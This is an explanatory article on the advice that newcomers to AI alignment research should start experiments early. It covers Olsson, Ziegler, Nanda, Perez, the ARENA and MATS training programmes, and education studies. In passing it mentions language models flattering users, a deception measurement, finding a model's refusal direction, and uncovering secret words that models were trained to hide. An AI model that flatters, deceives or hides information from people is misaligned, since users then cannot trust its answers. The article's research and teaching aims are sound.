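# The advice that new alignment researchers should experiment early and read less

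## What the advice says and where it came from

The advice is that newcomers to AI alignment research should learn a few basics, start running their own experiments within weeks, and leave most further reading until a project requires it. Many mentors in the field give some version of this advice, usually with a warning about long reading lists.

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. Empirical researchers do this by running experiments on models. For example, they might train the same model in two ways and measure which version deceives its users more often. Theoretical researchers work mainly through argument, definition and proof. Some of them study the foundations of agency, or what it means for any system to have goals and act on them. The advice developed among empirical researchers, and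 people disagree about whether it suits theorists.

The advice is most detailed in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these, or overwrite some of them and see whether the output changes. Neel Nanda has written much of the guidance for beginners in this field. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours introduced him on its podcast as head of the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

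Discussions of the advice often mention two training programmes, ARENA and MATS. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London course of four to five weeks whose material is free online. Participants spend most of the early days programming in pairs through structured exercises, with a short set of required readings, and finish with a one-week research project. In the interpretability week they rebuild results from key papers. The course that ran in May and June 2026 was completed by 26 people. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for a project of several months. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the main phase is ten to twelve weeks of full-time research with at least an hour of the mentor's time each week, and fellows can apply to continue for another six to twelve months. MATS counted 631 alumni when it opened applications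 for early 2027. Its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists an Empirical track for hands-on machine-learning experiments and a Theory track for the mathematical and philosophical principles behind agency and alignment.

### Olsson, Ziegler and "dive in"

The 80,000 Hours podcast episode *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2 November 2018) featured two engineers who had left doctorates and gone to work at AI laboratories. Catherine Olsson had spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience before joining OpenAI, and by the time of the recording she was at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Daniel Ziegler had gone on leave from a machine-learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks and was a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Both thought they had learned more at work than a doctorate would have taught them. Olsson told listeners that the best way to find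 out what is going on is "just to dive in".

She took the phrase from Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer who had retrained in the mathematics of agent foundations, a theoretical branch of the field. His essay *Dive in* is about life plans and barely mentions machine learning. Soares imagines two high-school students who want to change the world. Alice has an elaborate plan to become president of the United Nations. Bob correctly sees that the plan is hopeless and decides to improve his general abilities until he finds a better one. Soares would still bet on Alice, because at every step of her bad plan she can learn from facts and people what is wrong with it, provided she is willing to change her mind, while Bob gets no such correction at home.

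This is an argument against waiting, and it hardly counts against reading. One of the essay's sample plans is to read the AI papers in every subfield to understand the field better than anyone else. If that fails, Soares suggests apprenticing under as many people as possible.

Olsson argued against reading lists because she kept meeting people who were intimidated by lists of a dozen books or got lost in them. She advised, "Rather than learn X, try to learn to do X." Someone who sets out to learn reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error with a numerical reward, can't tell when they have finished, whereas someone implementing DQN, an algorithm that can learn to play Atari video games, can check at any point whether the program plays yet. She also urged learners to write down their study plan and show it to someone already in the job they wanted, who would probably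 tell them that half of it was unnecessary. She didn't object to reading widely for context, as long as people didn't mistake it for job preparation.

Olsson's written guide, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), came out with the episode. According to the guide, learners first need to implement and debug established algorithms, and they don't need to master an extensive reading list, do novel research or even work on safety at this stage. Olsson expected the stage to take at least 200 hours of focused work, but she recommended starting it by reading "a few dozen" key papers in a subfield. At Ziegler's pace of two hours per paper, three dozen papers would take 72 hours, more than a third of the 200-hour minimum.

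### Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler is the model case in both the episode and the guide. In January 2018 he had strong software skills but knew only basic machine learning. His research experience was in formal verification, where he had helped prove that a file system would never lose data. He asked Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, how to prepare for a job there. Amodei sent him a list, compiled by his colleague Josh Achiam, of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning, and told him to read them all and implement some.

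Ziegler did roughly that with a housemate for about six full-time weeks. They got through 20 to 30 of the papers, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That adds up to 40 to 60 hours, or between a sixth and a quarter of six 40-hour weeks. The true share may have been lower, since the pair worked twelve hours a day in some weeks. But the estimate also leaves out the hours they spent studying other people's code, of which there must have been many.

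The pair spent most of the remaining time on a handful of algorithms, at two to ten days each. 80,000 Hours lists DQN with some of its extensions, A2C, PPO and DDPG. Four algorithms at that rate would take 8 to 40 days, and six weeks has 30 working days, but the pair could fit them in because they worked on one while experiments for another were running. They tried each program on something easy, such as balancing a pole on a cart, before moving on to harder tasks like the Atari game Breakout. They stopped working on some programs once the code more or less worked, but continued with PPO until their version performed nearly as well as the one OpenAI had published.

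In that last stretch they learned things they had not found in any paper. Their PPO scored far below OpenAI's, and when they compared the two programs line by line, they found that exactly how the video frames were prepared (turned grey, combined and stacked) made a bigger difference than the real bugs they had fixed. They also spent a week finding a fault in a single operation of the software library TensorFlow, which silently failed to pass on the signal that a network learns from. Olsson had the same experience with papers, and told Wiblin and Harris that she got further by going through published code and making sure she understood every choice in it. Studying code is also a form of reading, but reading lists seldom include it.

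Ziegler got the job at OpenAI and an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He described his knowledge at the end of the six weeks as "definitely pretty shaky", and he had got through the interviews despite gaps in some machine-learning basics. In the guide he wishes he had spent a little more time on conceptual and mathematical fundamentals, though he thought the process had prepared him well overall.

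One success is weak evidence for a method. Ziegler said that few people had tried his route and that he would expect most to need longer. Olsson stressed that luck had played a part for both of them, and that if she had left her doctorate in a different year, OpenAI would not have been hiring people like her. The case does show that the original "hands-on" example included closely reading and discussing twenty or more papers, as the team's leader had instructed.

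### From 2018 to 2025

Olsson and Ziegler were mainly advising software engineers who wanted a job, often one implementing other people's ideas. Over the next seven years, mentors extended the advice to people who wanted to do their own research, and became stricter about limiting preparation. In a note added to Olsson's guide in February 2022, 80,000 Hours said that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

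The same year, Nanda told beginners in mechanistic interpretability to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with the insides of models. That leaves room for two hours of reading for every hour of coding, far more reading than Ziegler's advice allowed. Nanda offered a tour of the literature as one of several routes into the field, though he wanted people to code as they read and to understand a few papers deeply instead of skimming many. Nanda and Smith were firmer about prerequisites, saying that anyone who has the essentials should start writing code without first learning every skill that would be nice to have.

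A list of seven traps for new alignment researchers, also from 2022, begins with the belief that one must be up to date on the literature before contributing ideas. The reason it gives differs from Olsson's: certain kinds of idea come more easily to people who have not yet absorbed everyone else's framing of the problem. This is a reason to start thinking early, not to start coding early, and it applies to theorists as much as to experimenters. The last item is closer to Olsson's advice. It warns against spending years on mathematics and computer science, because a newcomer can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. The list ends by cautioning that people can also make the opposite mistake and never learn the mathematics they need.

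By September 2025 Nanda was advising learners to spend at most a month on the basics before moving on to projects of one to five days. He summarizes the advice in *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) as "Learn the minimum viable basics, then do research." He says a common mistake among academic types is to read for months before doing any coding.

Nanda's advice is stricter than Olsson's 2018 guide about preparation but more permissive about research. Olsson set a minimum of 200 hours of practice, while Nanda limited how long beginners should prepare. Olsson also told learners to stick to well-known algorithms and leave new research for later. Nanda treats research as the way to learn, even if it is messy at first, and has beginners read papers between bouts of coding. The biggest change is in how soon beginners should be asking their own questions.

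### The argument from feedback

Olsson, Ziegler and Nanda give much the same reasons for the advice, and these reasons do not all depend on the same conditions.

One argument for experimenting early is that it gives fast feedback. A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing the result and adjusting, and it is short when results come in minutes or hours. Nanda thinks someone who knows the basics of interpretability can run a simple experiment on a small model within minutes. A learner with a mistaken idea about the model may therefore discover the mistake the same afternoon, while someone reading could still hold it after ten papers. This argument depends on short loops, which not all empirical work has. Ziegler, for example, spent a week on a single cycle because of the TensorFlow fault.

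Fast results are not always informative either. Olsson pointed out that when a number in a machine-learning program comes out too large, there is usually no single line where it went wrong. She relied on crude checks with a clear answer, such as whether a network could at least memorise its training data.

Mentors also argue that learners find out what they still need to learn by working on a project. Ziegler took what he called a "depth-first" approach, going straight to the algorithms and returning to probability, statistics and linear algebra when he got stuck. He needed a fairly small part of each, for instance expected values and variance but no complicated surface integrals. This argument doesn't depend on quick results, since a mathematician who gets stuck in a proof also learns what she lacks, even if it takes her a month.

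One of Olsson's own examples shows a weakness in this approach, however. A gradient measures how a network's error would change if its internal settings changed slightly. Software calculates gradients automatically, so a beginner can get by for a while without understanding them. But when training stalls, someone who doesn't know what a gradient is won't think to inspect one. It is obvious from the project that something is wrong, but not what to read about. Olsson concluded that learners need to understand the concepts behind a few tools, and that this will help them more than mechanical skill with many. Some grounding therefore has to come first, or at least very early, though how much is an open question.

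The advice also rests on the claim that research skill comes from practice and correction, which holds to the degree that correction comes soon. Somebody who runs small experiments can practise debugging or designing a quick test many times in a week. But a month of experiments will do little for research taste, the judgement of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing, because months may pass before anyone can tell whether a question was a good one. Nanda therefore tells beginners not to worry about taste at the start and to rely on a mentor's if they can.

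Olsson offered her advice for only part of the field. She told Wiblin and Harris that some problems come with agreed tools and an agreed idea of progress, while others are problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. Her own area at the time, the study of tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, was of the first kind, and an early-stage researcher could start on it at once. She thought the second kind called for a very different kind of thinking. It is easy to run a quick experiment on such a problem, but hard to say what result would count as an answer. *The Plan*, a theory-first research agenda with a 2025 update, goes further and argues that even in engineering, trial and error typically works badly until theory has narrowed down what to try.

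## How much to learn before the first experiment

Nanda limits preparation to one working month, or about 200 hours, the same number that Olsson had set as a minimum. Someone who studies around a job can spread the hours over a longer period, and someone with a head start should finish sooner. Nanda assumes that learners can already write basic Python and know the introductory ideas of machine learning. He warns that they won't feel finished at the end of the month and tells them to move on anyway.

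A reader asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning anything specific to it. He replied that trying some of the basics is one of the best ways to choose. Many applicants to his MATS group are new to interpretability and spend a weekend on a small project, and he expects them to learn more from it about whether the work suits them than they would from reading. He made an exception for people who mainly want to know which area would do the most good, since trying things out helps less with that.

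### Nanda's first month

The main coding task is to write a small transformer from scratch. Transformers are the neural networks behind today's language models, and the usual one to copy is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Someone who has written those layers knows where the activations are and what changing them would do.

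Learners need to be fluent in linear algebra and know a little probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus. Nanda tells them to skip other mathematics unless they enjoy it. They should also learn to rent a suitable processor and use at least one software library for interpretability. He wants them to skim widely but read at least one paper carefully in full and write a summary of it.

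He lists four techniques as essential and says learners should understand each one well enough to code it on GPT-2 Small.

Activation patching tests which activations affect a model's answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Suppose the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one layer's activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run changes the answer to "Rome", the copied activations carried information the model uses to pick the city.

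A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will match a recognisable concept, and some items do. Beginners only have to write code that uses an existing autoencoder, not train their own.

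Maximum activating examples are the passages in a large collection of text that most strongly activate a particular neuron or dictionary item. If the top twenty passages for one neuron are all about baseball, a reader might first guess that the neuron responds to baseball, though further tests may show otherwise.

Nanda considers a learner ready when they can correctly explain the core of each technique to a friend or a language model. They may look things up and get help with the code, because he isn't testing memory. To practise, the learner gives a language model a long survey of the field's techniques, explains one of them in their own words, asks for corrections, and repeats this until the explanation is right. Language models tend to flatter the user, so Nanda suggests presenting the explanation as something a stranger wrote that seems wrong. It makes sense to require code as well as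 an explanation, because a fluent explanation can hide gaps that only show up in code.

### The happiness exercise

In one of Nanda's exercises, the learner tries to make a model such as GPT-2 Small write happier text without retraining it or changing the prompt. The learner does this by adding a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, to the model's activations. Nanda classes steering vectors as nice to have, but the exercise gives practice in the basic skills of recording activations and changing them while the model runs.

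The learner has a stronger language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. GPT-2 Small processes all 64, while the learner's code records the residual stream at a middle layer, for example the sixth of twelve. At that layer each token has its own list of 768 numbers. The code can average these lists over the tokens of each prompt and then over the 32 prompts in each set, which leaves one list for happy prompts and one for sad prompts. The steering vector *v* is the difference between them:

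*v* = (mean activation on happy prompts) − (mean activation on sad prompts)

The subtraction removes most of what the two sets share, such as being in English. The result should mostly reflect mood, along with any other differences between the sets.

When GPT-2 Small then writes a response to a new prompt, the code adds a multiple of *v* to the activation *h* at the same layer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

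The scale *α* sets the strength of the steering. Finally, the learner has a language model rate how happy the responses seem with and without steering, and checks that steering raises the score.

This example uses invented numbers, with three per token instead of 768. Suppose the happy mean is (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the sad mean is (0.5, 1.2, 0.5). Then *v* is (1.5, −0.2, 0.0). If the current activation is (1.0, 0.4, −0.3) and *α* is 2, the code replaces it with (4.0, 0.0, −0.3). The last number stays the same because it is 0.5 in both means.

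Nanda warns learners to leave out the first token of each prompt when they collect activations, because its values are often abnormally large. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the first token has a value of 300 at one position in the activation vector and every other token has 0 there. The average at that position is 30 for a prompt of ten tokens and 25 for a prompt of twelve. If the happy prompts all have ten tokens and the sad ones twelve, *v* will contain a 5 there that comes only from prompt length, more than three times the 1.5 that came from mood.

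He also tells them to try several values of the scale *α*, since the model's behaviour varies a lot with it. In the toy example, an *α* of 0.1 moves the first number only from 1.0 to 1.15, and the text might not change noticeably. An *α* of 20 moves it to 31, far beyond either mean, and the model might produce nonsense. Even if the happiness score rises at a good scale, they need further tests to tell whether the vector has anything specifically to do with happiness.

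### ARENA's timetable

ARENA's schedule follows much the same advice. It looks for applicants who code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA planned to send participants about eight hours of reading and exercises before the autumn 2026 course. A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work on exercises in pairs, and teaching assistants help anyone who gets stuck.

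In the interpretability week, participants build their own GPT-2 before they turn to published results. One of these results concerns indirect object identification, the task of finishing a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The original researchers identified which parts of GPT-2 Small do this, and participants work through the same steps in the exercises. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* follows almost the same pattern, with morning lectures, pair programming and a paper or two to replicate.

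Nanda recommends the same free exercises to people who study alone, though he tells them to skip many of them. They have access to the material but not to the lectures, the partner, the assistants or the deadlines.

ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June 2026 course, and 26 people finished. They rated their own skills out of ten before and after the course, and estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Each subject took one week.

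| Subject | Before | After | Estimated weeks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 5.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations of language models | 3.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

(ARENA gives the interpretability rating afterwards as 6.4 in one place and 6.3 in another.) Ratings for specific tasks rose more. Confidence in building a DQN agent, one of the algorithms Ziegler practised on, went from 3.3 to 7.9.

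Participants' estimates of how long they would have needed to learn the material alone add up to 9.6 weeks. ARENA gives this figure alongside the course's five-week length, but the fifth week was for projects, so the figure should be compared with the four weeks of teaching. By these estimates, the course was about 2.4 times as fast as studying alone.

Only the first two subjects in the table overlap much with Nanda's first month. Together they come to 5.0 weeks, or 200 hours at 40 hours a week, which is exactly his limit. But twelve of these participants had doctorates or were studying for one, and eight had already worked or done research in AI safety. A less experienced person who tried to do every exercise would probably overrun the month, so the limit only makes sense with Nanda's advice to skip things.

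Learners may struggle more to finish a curriculum at all than to get through it quickly. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, taught part of ARENA's material in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025 through 14 weeks of Saturday sessions. Of 21 participants, 19 completed it. On average, they put their chance of getting through the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8%, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each person and paid back 165 to those who finished, so the teaching was not the only reason people kept coming. One ARENA participant likewise thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all, rather than speed.

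TARA's participants averaged about eleven hours a week, including Saturdays and home study. At that pace, Nanda's 200 hours would take more than four months.

Around ten of ARENA's 26 participants criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, though about as many praised them. Suggested remedies included lengthening the lectures and shortening pair programming, having participants read the material first and ask questions in a later session, and handing out a short outline the evening before. Even some people who had chosen a hands-on course wanted more explanation before they started coding.

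### The limits of self-ratings

ARENA had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much the same people would have improved if they had spent five full-time weeks on the free exercises or on reading papers. Everyone also took the same course in the same order, so the ratings don't show whether it is better to code early or read first.

Self-ratings also depend on how modest people are. Participants in this course rated their initial skill in reinforcement learning at 3.0, compared with 4.0 in the previous course. ARENA doubted that the group was weaker and thought it more likely that its many doctoral students from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. Someone who rates themselves too low at the start can show a gain without learning anything, and a significant minority of participants said afterwards that they had underestimated themselves. In its report on the previous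 course, ARENA acknowledged that self-assessment measures improvement imperfectly.

Even a real gain may not be due to the course. Evaluations had the largest rise in the table, 3.6 points, but participants thought they could have learned that material alone in little more than the week they spent on it. Their estimates of how long it would take to learn a topic alone also vary between courses. For interpretability, the average fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over the latest three courses. The latest figure may be lower partly because several participants got only about halfway through that week's material.

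Job outcomes have the same problem. TARA tracked 15 of its 2025 graduates and found that nine had a fellowship or a job in AI safety within a year, but some of them might have done so without the program.

### Experiments on teaching

Education researchers have run controlled comparisons on related questions, with school pupils, undergraduates and medical students. None of the work below tested trainee researchers.

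*Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (Kirschner, Sweller and Clark, 2006) is the best-known case against leaving beginners to work things out for themselves. It argues from a review of other people's studies, not a meta-analysis, so it gives no overall effect size. Some of its strongest evidence comes from experiments that compare solving problems with studying the same problems with the solutions written out. Beginners in algebra learned more from studying the solutions. Kirschner and colleagues explain that people can hold only a few new things in mind at once, and that searching for a solution uses up the capacity they need for learning. The advantage of studying solutions disappears and then reverses as learners become more expert.

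They also reject the idea, close to Nanda's advice, that people should learn a discipline by working the way its professionals do. Their closest example to research training is problem-based medical school, where students learn by diagnosing patients' symptoms in groups. They cite a 1993 meta-analysis by Albanese and Mitchell, which found that these students scored lower on basic science exams and higher on clinical performance, but ordered more unnecessary tests. Another review from the same year found no clinical advantage.

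The review also found that less able learners who chose a less guided version of a course tended to like it, even though they learned less from it. ARENA's average enjoyment score of 8.8 out of 10 is therefore weak evidence of learning.

But ARENA's exercises are structured and help is always at hand, so the review's criticism of unguided teaching doesn't apply to it. Nanda's first month is also fairly guided, because much of it is tutorials. The criticism applies more to a beginner who starts from an empty file in the first week with no tutorial or mentor. It also doesn't support spending a month reading papers, since few papers take a novice through a method step by step. A computing educator discussing the review in Communications of the ACM found it unintuitive, because it seemed obvious that people learn to program by programming, but accepted that the evidence was strong.

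*Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman et al., 2014) pooled 225 studies of undergraduate courses that compared traditional lectures with classes in which students spent at least some of the time on problems or discussion. Exam scores were 0.47 standard deviations higher with active learning, enough to lift an average student to about the 68th percentile of the lecture group. The odds of failing were 1.95 times as high with lectures. This supports giving much of the day to exercises, as ARENA does, but the active classes still had teachers, and the studies compared them with lectures, not reading.

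Sinha and Kapur's meta-analysis comes closest to addressing the question of order. It covers 166 comparisons from 53 studies, mostly of mathematics at school or university, between students who tried problems on a new concept before being taught it and students who had the lesson first. Those who started with problems did better on understanding the concept and applying it elsewhere, by 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). An adjustment for unpublished studies raised the estimate to 0.87, but such adjustments usually lower an effect, so the smaller figure is safer. Order made practically no difference to how well students carried out procedures. For example, Sinha says in Tech & Learning's *Study* that students learn to calculate a standard deviation equally well either way, but that trying problems first helps them understand why the steps work.

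All the students in these studies eventually got the lesson, and the benefit was larger when the teacher built it on the students' own failed attempts. A newcomer who experiments alone gets no such lesson unless they find a mentor or read the relevant work soon afterwards. For general skills, though, the results favoured teaching first. These skills included changing one variable at a time in an experiment, which new researchers certainly need to be able to do.

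These studies lasted hours or days, and they varied the order or style of teaching, not the length of preparation. The only evidence newcomers have for the one-month figure is Nanda's judgement as a mentor.

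## Choosing, running and ending the first small projects

Nanda tells learners to follow the month of basics with two to four weeks of mini-projects, which are throwaway research projects of one to five days each. He divides research into four activities: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing a hypothesis about it, and writing up the findings. Mini-projects are for practising exploration and hypothesis testing, which give the fastest feedback. A learner without a mentor to suggest a problem can start with a small extension to a published paper.

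One of Nanda's starter projects builds on the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. Looking for that direction in another model is easy because the data already exist, but looking for a similar direction for another concept is harder. Another project uses models that Bartosz Cywiński trained to keep a secret word, which the learner tries to uncover by as many methods as possible. Nanda would rather people picked any of these projects than searched for the best one.

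### Exploring before testing

Nanda says that working out what is going on, and what the plan should be, often takes more than half of a project, though beginners often think they need a plan at every moment. He wants them to make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough. Someone who has learned nothing in two hours should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem. Before any experiment longer than 30 minutes, they should ask whether they could learn as much from something quicker. For someone who is stuck, he suggests quick remedies such as reading the model's outputs, changing the prompt, or setting a five-minute timer and listing possible explanations.

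The two-hour rule only makes sense when experiments are quick. If a run takes all night, a researcher will have learned nothing from it after two hours, however good the approach. The rule could also encourage people to give up at the first difficulty, and Nanda warns against switching ideas so often that they never learn to get unstuck.

Exploration usually produces a hunch. The learner then spends five minutes listing ways it could be false and turns the list into experiments. When the project ends, Nanda asks the learner to spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. An hour is about an eighth of the working time on a one-day project.

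### Sprints that end by default

After three or four weeks, the projects gradually become longer and more ambitious. Nanda recommends sprints of one to two weeks, each followed by a review of an hour or two to decide whether to continue. The default is to change project unless the current one feels truly promising, because beginners' early ideas often fail and people find it hard to abandon them. He also allows more time before changing course within a sprint. Five hours without learning anything new is a reason to try another approach, and two days is a reason to think seriously about another project.

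Learners now start choosing their own problems and writing up results. Nanda suggests spending at least an hour listing 20 or more ideas. Those with a mentor should score each idea out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores, then discuss the biggest differences. This gives them feedback on their taste in an afternoon instead of months. But it teaches them to predict the mentor's scores, and Nanda warns that many mentors have poor taste or taste that doesn't suit interpretability.

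### A weekend as a test of fit

The weekend project Nanda recommends as a test of fit resembles the application task for his MATS group. In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (Nanda, 2025), his call for applications due that August, he asked for about 12 hours of work, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of the applicant's choice. Applicants could study as long as they liked beforehand and take two extra hours for an executive summary. He wanted a clear hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and ideally something he didn't already know. He strongly recommended using AI but said he would reject write-ups that read like careless AI text.

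About 32 people would then spend five weeks online in a compressed version of the stages above, with three part-time weeks of study and mini-projects and then a full-time two-week sprint in pairs. The best eight or so would go on to twelve weeks of supervised research in person. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave the same numbers for the next round, with applications due on 23 December 2025. MATS's general application for the cohort starting in January 2027 requires less research. Empirical applicants who pass the first stage take one or two standard tests of research taste and technical skill, with three to five hours for the coding test. Individual mentors may add their own work tests.

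Nanda has heard from rejected applicants who enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. People who hated it are less likely to have written to him. A weekend on the task can show whether someone minds being confused for most of a day, but it is weak evidence of whether they will eventually choose good problems.

### Perez's order of experiments

Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher who has mentored MATS fellows, gives similar advice for experiments that don't examine a model's internals. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), he recommends trying an idea in this order, skipping a step only for a very strong reason:

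1. Send 10 to 100 messages to various chat models, and improve the prompt in response to their mistakes.
2. Add one to ten very good examples of the desired output to the prompt.
3. Find a source of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
4. Use best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers and having a classifier or another model pick the best. Perez considers 8 answers acceptable and 100 great.
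5. Fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the desired output.
6. Use reinforcement learning, as a last resort, because it takes more time and computing power and needs more complicated code.

Fifty messages with a model may be enough to show whether it can write good test questions, without any training. Best-of-N comes before reinforcement learning partly because it shows what the classifier rewards. If the classifier always scores the longest answer highest, the learner can see this in an hour, before spending days training a model to write long answers.

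Perez wants frequently repeated runs to take no more than about 16 hours, so that the researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and prepare the next during the day. To shorten a run, he suggests using a smaller model or cutting the test set to 1,000 examples, or even 300. With a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points for 300 examples and about 3 for 1,000. 300 examples are therefore enough to detect a large effect, but not a difference of two or three points.

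Perez also gives rough weights for what makes a strong collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, of which 45 points are for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to make things work. Driving the project's direction counts for 20%, clear communication for 5% and everything else for 5%. Someone at the top of his scale discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked. Perez was slow at implementation six months into research, and he thinks most people can become good to great on these criteria in 6 to 18 months.

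Perez applies these weights to people he supervises. He often sets the direction for junior collaborators, so he weighs their execution even more heavily. Arthur Conmy, another mentor, has a similar preference because he finds it easier to steer a fellow's project than to teach someone from scratch to execute fast (MATS, *Arthur Conmy*). Neither mentor claims that direction matters little to the value of research.

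In an interview about choosing projects, Perez described spending a day on quick experiments, writing up the results with a motivation, and using colleagues' comments to help decide whether to continue. He cautioned that following whatever looks promising probably works less well for junior researchers unless a mentor provides or checks the direction. One reader objected that even Perez would produce mediocre projects this way, which would be published and discussed but which somebody else would have done anyway. Perez replied that they probably disagreed about whether a lack of ideas or a lack of execution holds alignment back more. The objection matters little for a throwaway project, since nobody needs its result, but it applies to the longer projects that come later.

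### Five days with a steering vector

This project and all its numbers are invented. A small chat model makes up answers to questions about people who don't exist. When someone asks what the explorer Halvard Prynne discovered, it names an island. A learner uses the same kind of subtraction as in the happiness exercise to build a steering vector meant to make the model respond that it doesn't know.

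**Day 1.** The learner writes 40 questions about invented people and has a stronger language model judge each reply, which passes if it doesn't make up a fact. Without steering, 8 replies pass, compared with 26 at the best of five steering strengths. The learner writes down that, if the vector really works, random vectors should leave the score near 8, the effect should carry over to new questions, and the vector should do at least as well as asking the model to admit ignorance.

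**Day 2.** Any large push might disturb the model enough to change its answers, so the learner compares the steering vector *v* with random vectors of equal size. Each random vector *r* has to be rescaled to the length of *v*:

*r*′ = *r* × (length of *v*) / (length of *r*)

If *v* is (3, 4, 0), its length is 5. A random draw of (1, −2, 2) has length 3, so the learner multiplies it by 5/3 to match, which gives (1.67, −3.33, 3.33). Ten such vectors, added at the same layer and strength as *v*, produce 22 passes on average, with a range of 17 to 27. They add 14 passes on average, compared with 18 for *v*, and one of them adds more than *v* does.

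On day 3, the learner reads the replies for the first time. Of the 26 passes, 17 are broken text, often one word repeated down the page. The judge passed them because they contain no made-up facts. Only 9 replies admit ignorance, compared with 8 without steering. The learner tells the judge to count only replies that admit ignorance, and tries several lower steering strengths at which the text stays readable. The best of these strengths produces 14 such replies, while random vectors average 8, so there may be a small effect.

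**Day 4.** The learner writes 40 new questions and keeps the strength fixed. With the vector, the model admits it doesn't know 9 times, compared with 7 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier 14 was probably partly luck, because the learner had picked the strength that did best on those questions. Telling the model to say when it doesn't know gets 27 admissions.

| Replies out of 40 | Unchanged model | Steering vector | Random vectors (average) | Plain instruction |
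|---|---|---|---|---|
| First questions, no made-up fact | 8 | 26 | 22 | not run |
| Same replies, admits ignorance | 8 | 9 | 7 | not run |
| First questions, lower strength | 8 | 14 | 8 | not run |
| New questions, lower strength | 7 | 9 | 8 | 27 |

**Day 5.** The learner writes a page on the negative result and spends an hour on the review. Reading twenty replies on the first day would have exposed the broken text before any of the other tests. The plain instruction still needs to be tested with some questions about real people, because a model that claimed ignorance about everything would score 40.

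Published work can fail in the same way. Nanda cites a method for removing particular knowledge from a model that its inventors thought relied on a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because the effect came from adding something large enough to break the model. He also says that anyone who wants others to use a steering vector has to show that it works better than changing the prompt.

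### How first projects go wrong

A project is probably too ambitious if it has produced no result by the end of the first day and none is planned for the second. Nanda tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power or build on highly technical papers. If the learner above had started by training a new sparse autoencoder, they might have spent the whole week getting it to train.

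Spending weeks on infrastructure is harder to spot because it feels productive. The sign is a growing codebase with no new plots. Perez favours speed over code quality and would improve poor tools only once they noticeably slow the project down. A useful check is to name the experiment that needs each new piece of code.

Beginners also often become confident in a direction before they have learned to doubt bad ideas, according to Nanda, though he thinks being badly wrong once or twice is good for them. One sign of overconfidence is that they can't name a result that would change their mind. Early confidence is risky even when a first test supports the idea. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in ten of a beginner's hunches is true, and that a quick first test supports 80% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. Out of 100 hunches, 8 true and 18 false ones will pass, so a hunch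 that passes is still more than twice as likely to be false as true.

People who want a positive result tend to change the measure or drop awkward prompts after seeing the data, and then show only their best examples. The learner on day 3 also changed the measure, but for a reason unrelated to how the change would affect the score, and then tested the new measure on new questions. Nanda recommends tracking which claims came before the results and including randomly chosen examples in every write-up. He says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of those who exaggerate their results.

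### When AI writes the code

In September 2025 Nanda wrote that his MATS fellows had improved strikingly over six months, and he attributed a good part of the improvement to better language models. But he was comparing different people, and he was judging work they had done with AI, which doesn't show how much they had learned.

His own advice is that people learning a new library should try to write the code themselves and use an AI model as a tutor, without copying and pasting its code. In a research project, though, he wants them to use AI coding tools heavily, preferably ones that make the code easy to read. If AI wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he recommends rewriting it by hand before publication to catch hidden bugs.

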